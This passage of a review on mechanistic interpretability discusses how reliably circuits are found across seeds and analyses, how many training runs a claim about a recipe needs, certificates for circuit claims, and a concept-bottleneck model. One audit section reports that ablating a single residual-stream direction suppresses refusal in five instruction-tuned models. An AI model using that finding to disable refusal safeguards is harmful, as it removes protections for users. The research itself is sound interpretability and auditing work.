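In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to predict "D". They used five sets of words, one from each of four frequency ranges and one mixture weighted by frequency. For each set, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

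The extraction method, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time, replacing the activations each one carries with those from a corrupted prompt. It discards the connection if the output hardly changes. The table shows the average overlap between two circuits from the same model, again as a share of all the connections in either circuit.

| Model | Same frequency range, new sample | Different frequency ranges |
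|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% |

Circuits extracted from Pythia-1.4B for common words and for rare words differ in nearly two-thirds of their connections. But circuits extracted separately for words of the same frequency differ almost as much, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the model handles common and rare words differently.

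The connections that appeared in only one condition were not specialized either. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them to the connections found in all five conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words they came from and by 73 points on other words. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in all five conditions had only 14–67% of the full circuit's accuracy. Using the connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy, so a strict definition of "shared" can exclude connections that would make the shared set nearly sufficient.

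Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with common words and prompts with rare ones. In the same four models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, and matching the frequency of the donor's words made almost no difference. However, these swaps were in late layers, where the activations may already contain the answer. The results therefore show that each model stores the answer in the same format for common and rare words, but they don't show that it computes the answer in the same way.

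Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their methods could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. They first used ablation to confirm that the two rules relied on different components in six models. In those models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for different rules. The parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

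Their main result covers one model family and mostly one task, and there was little reason to expect models to copy rare words by a different method. The result shows that different circuits can implement the same mechanism, but it doesn't show that they always do.

### Different mechanisms within one task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that a circuit can also hide real differences. They extracted a circuit from a Llama model with eight billion parameters, using a mixture of two tasks: addition and recalling which object a prompt had placed in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 means the circuit contributes nothing.

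| Circuit extracted from | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks because it combined parts of the two separate circuits. A high score therefore does not show that a circuit represents a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within a task. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in seven pairs, neither did.

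The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms, because a failure in one direction may only mean that one circuit is larger. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if it exceeded the variation expected from the choice of test examples. They did not account for variation from extracting the circuit again, so some failures near their cutoff may be noise.

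One proposed method groups a task's examples by which connections matter for each one, then extracts a circuit for each group. This grouping separated the variants in all seven of the clearest pairs. Four of the seven also produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants, compared with two with random groups. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

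### What counts as a different mechanism

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen and colleagues) and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou and colleagues) disagree mostly about definitions. Both papers, which share an author (Jingcheng Niu), report that many sets of connections can pass the same tests. Chen and colleagues call these sets different mechanisms because they contain different connections, while Bayat Makou and colleagues treat them as one mechanism if they work equally well on the same inputs.

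Neither definition is enough to tell whether two circuits use the same algorithm. The two circuits in the hand-built XOR network share no neurons and give identical outputs on every input, but they use different algorithms. The copying task provides more direct evidence of a shared algorithm, because the previous-token and induction heads were concentrated in the connections that all five conditions shared.

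The number of valid circuits also depends on how much of the model's output they must reproduce. Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, on indirect-object identification. When circuits had to reproduce only the choice of name, the lowest overlap between two runs was 6%. When they had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. Sun and Toneva note that adding a component that doesn't affect the output also turns any valid circuit into another, unless the criteria require the smallest circuit. Finding the smallest one is generally impractical.

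It is still unclear whether a model normally uses several independent routes at once. Chen and colleagues say that it does, but they tested their circuits with the other connections switched off. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their own results are consistent with independent routes but don't prove them. The answer may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families and found alternative circuits more often when the model was unsure of its answer.

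Other evidence suggests that different circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in how to analyze a model and obtained circuits that functioned differently.

### Repeating the analysis before comparing seeds

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux et al., 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on both the model and the method of analysis. It notes that researchers rarely report the estimate's uncertainty. Studies that compare networks trained from different random seeds therefore need repeated analyses of a single network as a baseline.

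The Pythia results show how large this baseline can be. Suppose circuits from two seeds of a model like Pythia-1.4B overlap by 37%. If repeated analyses of either model overlap by only 38.5%, nearly all of the apparent difference between the seeds comes from the method. The seeds may still differ, but this comparison would be almost no evidence that they do.

A useful baseline must include every source of variation that affects the comparison. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined EAP-IG, a popular method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection. The circuits it found changed when the researchers drew new prompts from the same source and when they reworded the prompts. A modified method substantially reduced the variation from drawing new prompts. The paper attributes the variation from rewording to the model, because differently worded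 prompts tend to activate different circuits. Two teams that study different seeds with differently worded prompts could therefore mistake an effect of the prompts for an effect of the seed.

The circuit that ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it considers the heads within each layer. When Chen and colleagues changed only this order in GPT-2, the resulting circuits shared just 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one of them. This also affects comparisons between seeds. Head numbers are arbitrary, so ACDC's default order can take corresponding heads in a different order in each model. A fair baseline would shuffle the heads of a single model before each repeat. It would also apply the same head-matching procedure used for circuits from different seeds, because matching errors reduce overlap.

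Measures that are less sensitive to individual connections can vary much less within a single network. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on a new sample of words from the same frequency range, its accuracy stayed within 2% of the original on average, even in models where most connections changed. *CircuitSteer* (2026) extracted circuits from a Gemma model using two different samples of examples. The circuits' connections overlapped by only 58–77%, but the steering vectors computed from them had cosine similarities of 0.90–0.97. A difference between seeds would therefore be easier to detect with these measures than by comparing lists of connections.

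Researchers can also use repeated analyses to improve the circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the analysis settings and sorts connections by how often they appear, which separates a stable core from connections that depend on the settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting at least three circuits per condition, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, or roughly ten hours each. At that rate, analysing ten networks trained from different seeds five times each would take about 490 GPU hours, not including training time.

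## What a finding from one trained model can claim

Suppose a researcher finds that removing one direction from a language model's residual stream stops the model from refusing harmful requests. The finding could support three claims, each broader than the last:

- **About one model:** this model's refusals depend on that direction.
- **About a recipe:** most models trained this way have refusals that depend on a single direction.
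- **Universal:** every model that refuses reliably does so through a single direction.

An audit of a deployed model only needs to establish a claim about that model. Users interact with the same weights that the auditor examined, so findings from a model trained with another seed cannot refute the result. The auditor may still be wrong, for instance because repeating the analysis would give a different circuit, but further experiments on the same weights can reveal this.

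Anyone who applies a finding from one model to a retrained version is assuming that the training procedure produces the same result each time. Reusing the original seed doesn't guarantee this, since it did not reproduce the original model's weaknesses in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study. A successor fine-tuned from the same weights is more likely to keep the mechanism, but Tigges and colleagues found that different attention heads can take over a function even within one training run.

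Universal claims also require a representative sample of models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* identifies a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and points out that nobody has clear principles for choosing such a sample. As an example of the resulting bias, Biderman and colleagues note that researchers usually present their findings as facts about language models in general, even though the training data are often at least 90% English.

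A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, and sometimes it is possible to prove that one exists. A proof by He and colleagues shows that every recurrent network of the kind they study has a counterpart without loops that gives the same outputs at any chosen delay. Loops therefore can't be necessary for the behavior, although training might still nearly always produce them. Trott suggests that mechanisms are more likely to recur across models if they operate directly on tokens and clearly help predict the next token, as induction heads do. That is a reason to look for such mechanisms in new models, but it does not show how many models have them.

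### How many runs a claim about a recipe needs

If a share p of a recipe's runs have some mechanism, the chance that n independent runs all have it is pⁿ. When all n runs do have it, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, any share that would give this result less than 5% of the time. The lower bound on the share is therefore

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs examined, all with the mechanism | Lower bound on its share among runs |
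|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |

So a finding from one run is compatible with 95% of runs working some other way. A researcher needs 29 runs, all with the same mechanism, to show that at least 90% of runs share it, and 299 to show that at least 99% do. If 12% of runs belong to a minority group, as in the BERT experiment, it takes 24 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

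The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If 50 runs start from the same pretrained weights and all develop a mechanism, the 94% bound applies only to fine-tuning from those weights. The 50 runs count as a single sample of the whole recipe, which includes pretraining.

It also assumes that the test for the mechanism is reliable. Suppose a test always detects the mechanism but also passes half of the runs that lack it. Ten passes out of ten then give a lower bound of 48% instead of 74%. A test that looks only at attention patterns could easily produce such false passes, since heads with different functions can attend to the same tokens.

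Finally, researchers have to fix the criterion for success before they see the results, because setting it afterward would let them choose which figure to report. In the five Stanford GPT-2 models, two heads were enough to carry the answer in every model at a success threshold of 90%, which gives a lower bound of 55%. At a threshold of 95%, two heads were enough in only three of the five models, and the lower bound falls to 19%.

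### When experiments can settle a claim about one model

Even for one model, researchers can test only a finite number of prompts. He et al. developed a theory of which claims such experiments can settle and how much testing they require. In this theory, a certificate is a rule for when to stop an experiment and assert a claim. If the claim is false, the chance of asserting it must be at most a small value α, whatever the true mechanism is.

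To assert a claim safely, an experiment has to rule out every mechanism that would make it false. The hardest one to rule out is the one whose results would look most like those of the real model. He and colleagues measure how far apart the two sets of results are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over interventions that the experimenter has chosen as well as possible. They call this the information distance, D*. If it is zero, no amount of data can settle the claim. Otherwise, a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs, on average, at least

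log(1/α) / D*

interventions. With α at 5%, the top of this fraction is about 3.0.

One possible claim is that some pair of heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time. In the Stanford model with seed 21, the best pair succeeds 96.3% of the time. The nearest model in which the claim is false is one where this pair succeeds exactly 90% of the time. The information distance between the two models is about 0.028, so the experiment needs at least 106 interventions. In the model with seed 49, the best pair succeeds 90.7% of the time, so the distance is about 0.00028 and the minimum is roughly 11,000 interventions.

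Both models need exactly two heads, but establishing the same true claim takes about 100 times as much work in one as in the other. Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the work. The certificates that He and colleagues tested on circuits followed this pattern and needed 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum.

An auditor who sees only outputs cannot distinguish two models that always give the same outputs, even if their internal mechanisms differ. Recording most of a network's units may not be enough either. For example, He and colleagues considered integrated information, a quantity that one theory of consciousness uses to measure how far a system acts as a whole, in a network of four units. If one unit is never recorded, a valid 95% interval must be, on average, at least 84% as wide as the largest value the quantity can take, however much data the experimenter collects.

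Researchers more often estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold. He et al. tested this practice on circuits whose true success rate was half a percentage point too low to support the claim. It accepted these false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Part of the problem is that the researcher picks the best of many candidate circuits, and that circuit often did well on the batch by luck. The certificates accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 trials.

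### Audits of seven language models

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models on indirect-object identification, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. The models came from the Qwen, SmolLM and Granite families and had 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each model-task pair they audited, they searched for small sets of attention heads that carried the answer and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot. They then recorded their claims, and how much testing they expected each to need, before testing them on new prompts.

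They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims, so the ranges were, if anything, slightly too wide. Every certified set of heads also passed on a separate validation sample.

He and his colleagues registered only claims that the pilot already supported, and tested only those they expected to have the resources to test, so the high success rate does not mean that nearly all claims about circuits are true. It shows that researchers can confirm well-chosen claims and predict the resources this will take.

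The wording of a claim affects how much testing it needs. One successful example is enough to show that some set of three heads is sufficient, but showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller set, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions for all the pairs of heads in a model. He and colleagues established the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task.

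They also audited refusal in the five models that refused most harmful requests. Using 120 to 200 test requests per model, they certified that removing a single direction from the residual stream prevents refusal more than 90% of the time. On a larger set of 572 harmful requests, refusal rates fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a typical refusal phrase, so these figures do not show whether the other responses were useful.

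Each of these certificates applies to only one model. The live tests of all 220 certified claims used about 340,000 interventions, but each model is still a single training run of its recipe. *Certified Circuits* (2026) has the same limit. It repeated its analysis of image classifiers with 40 seeds and obtained circuits that overlapped by 97% on average, but the seeds changed only the analysis, not the training.

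A researcher could certify the same claim in several runs and then apply the sampling calculation. If each certification has at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, ten successes out of ten give a lower bound of 73% on the share of runs in which the claim is true. A perfect test would give almost the same bound, so the main limit would be the number of runs.

### More runs or coarser descriptions

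More training runs give the most direct evidence about a recipe, but they take a lot of compute. One pretraining run of Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built, took about 161,000 GPU-hours. Ten runs would take about 1.6 million GPU-hours, and even if a mechanism appeared in all ten, they could show only that it appears in at least 74% of runs.

The PolyPythias models, which several studies use to compare seeds, have at most 410 million parameters. For the largest commercial models, usually only the developer could make such a comparison, because outsiders lack the training data and have access to only one run.

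Biderman and colleagues add that comparing seeds involves choosing what to explain. Researchers who keep only what recurs across seeds treat the details of each run as noise, which is reasonable for a theory of training. But an auditor needs those details, because a dangerous mechanism that appears in one run out of 100 still matters if a company deploys the model from that run.

Researchers can also describe mechanisms more coarsely. Biderman and colleagues argue that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of detail, because the neurons involved can change while the broader mechanism stays the same. The layer can vary too, as it did for the heads that Rivière and Trott studied.

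A coarse description can be too broad to predict much. Researchers may also have reached it by dropping every detail that differed between the original runs, in which case its agreement across those runs is no evidence that it will hold in new ones. And even the general rule can vary between runs, as it did in the BERT models. Still, a coarse finding can reduce the work of a new audit. If previous-token heads usually form in the third or fourth layer of a design, an auditor can look there first, then use interventions to identify the head that matters in the deployed model.

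### Studying how training produces mechanisms

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study the training process as well as finished models. They object to developers training a model and then patching its faults, an approach they call "fix it in post". For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place.

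Their central argument is that an account of the training process could apply to every model the process produces, whereas an account of one set of weights applies only to those weights. They propose measuring progress by three increasingly difficult abilities:

- predicting a model's properties before training finishes
- intervening when a run is going wrong
- designing a procedure that reliably produces the properties developers want

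Developers can predict the overall loss of a large training run from smaller ones, but progress on predicting other properties is slower. Researchers working with the Pythia models predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text seen late in training. Early experiments found no such effect, but later work with better methods confirmed the prediction. Without training a large model, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages it will memorize.

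Training history can also correct a mistaken view of how a finished network works. Researchers found that neurons responding to a single image class harmed image classifiers' performance, and later traced these neurons to an early stage of training. Such neurons had once seemed a promising way to understand the classifiers, and a researcher who saw only the final network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of its mechanism.

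Some researchers think that neural networks are too complex, or training too random, for a useful theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes and still make good statistical predictions. But thermodynamics predicts the pressure of a gas, not the path of each molecule. Similarly, a theory of training might predict how often a training recipe produces a given mechanism, but an auditor would still have to check whether the deployed model has it.

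Others argue that safety problems are too urgent to wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that developers need short-term fixes, and want research on training to supplement them. More basically, a training history from one seed is also a sample of one. Qin and colleagues found runs that settled on different grammatical rules and others that never settled, so a detailed history of one run could be misleading about the rest. To support claims about a training recipe, researchers have to repeat the training or vary it deliberately.

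### Useful explanations that are not unique

Researchers could instead accept that a model has several valid explanations and ask only whether an explanation is good enough for a particular purpose. The refusal audit fits this approach. It showed that removing one direction suppresses refusal, which is useful to know even if removing a different direction would also work.

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on its use, and one that correctly predicts a network's answers may be useless for controlling them. In the hand-built XOR network of the previous section, an explanation based only on neurons A and B predicts every answer correctly. But removing A and B would not disable the computation, because C and D would still carry it out.

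An explanation can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Biderman and colleagues recommend testing explanations under conditions where the proposed mechanism should still work but likely shortcuts should not, much as stress tests reveal differences between models that ordinary tests miss. The researchers also want explanations to be more than useful, since a formula can predict a property well without explaining why training produces it. An auditor deciding whether to release a model may not need to know why, but a developer planning the next training run probably does.

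### Constraining what training can produce

Madsen and colleagues tried to reduce the number of possible explanations before training began. They used language models to tag a sample of documents with topics, styles and other properties, and grouped the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts. They then trained an annotator to label the training text with these concepts.

Steerling-8B has an extra module between its last transformer layer and its output. The module splits the score of each possible output token y into a sum:

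score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part the concepts don't explain. Additional loss terms train the module to recognize the labeled concepts and to rely less on the unexplained part. The model also learns to fill in masked tokens, so masked text is a familiar kind of input and researchers can mask a word to measure its effect.

Madsen and colleagues say that this design constrains the Rashomon set. Training runs would still produce different weights, but every run would use the same list of concepts and calculate their contributions in the same way. Explanations of two runs would at least refer to the same concepts, unlike explanations based on the features of two separately trained sparse autoencoders.

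However, models that share a vocabulary can still give different explanations. The regression models in the first section also added up contributions from named variables, yet their reliance on x1 ranged from 1.0 to 8.6. Concepts that often occur together, such as "hospitals" and "medicine", could be just as interchangeable, so one run might attribute an answer mainly to "hospitals" and another mainly to "medicine".

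Much of the model also remains unconstrained. During training, the model learns about 100,000 further concepts in the module that are not named in advance, and these could differ between runs. After the second stage of training, the module accounted for about 88% of the model's predictions by Madsen and colleagues' measure, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. The transformer layers below the module could detect the same concept with different circuits. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover every neuron or attention head.

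The concept module's effect on Steerling-8B's performance is hard to isolate, because the comparison models were trained on different data and used two to 16 times as much computing power. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five of the same models. Its relative shortfall against those five grew from about 10% to 26%, although the two sets of benchmarks differ.

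Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how loss improves with scale. But their estimates for much larger models are uncertain. The 90% interval for the loss Steerling's design would approach with unlimited computing power runs from about 0.1 to 2.5. Steerling-8B reached a loss of 2.72, slightly worse than the predicted 2.61. Removing the unexplained part of the score would have made the explanations complete, but they kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

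The argument that Steerling has a smaller Rashomon set is based on its design, not on measured agreement between training runs with different seeds. The scaling experiments compare model sizes, amounts of data and architectures, so they cannot show whether two runs of the same recipe would explain an answer in the same way. Bali and colleagues measured agreement between seeds for attention heads and found that weight decay made the heads more repeatable in deeper models. A first test of Steerling's design would be to train a small version from several seeds with the same concept library, give each run the same prompts, and compare how much each concept contributes to the same output tokens.
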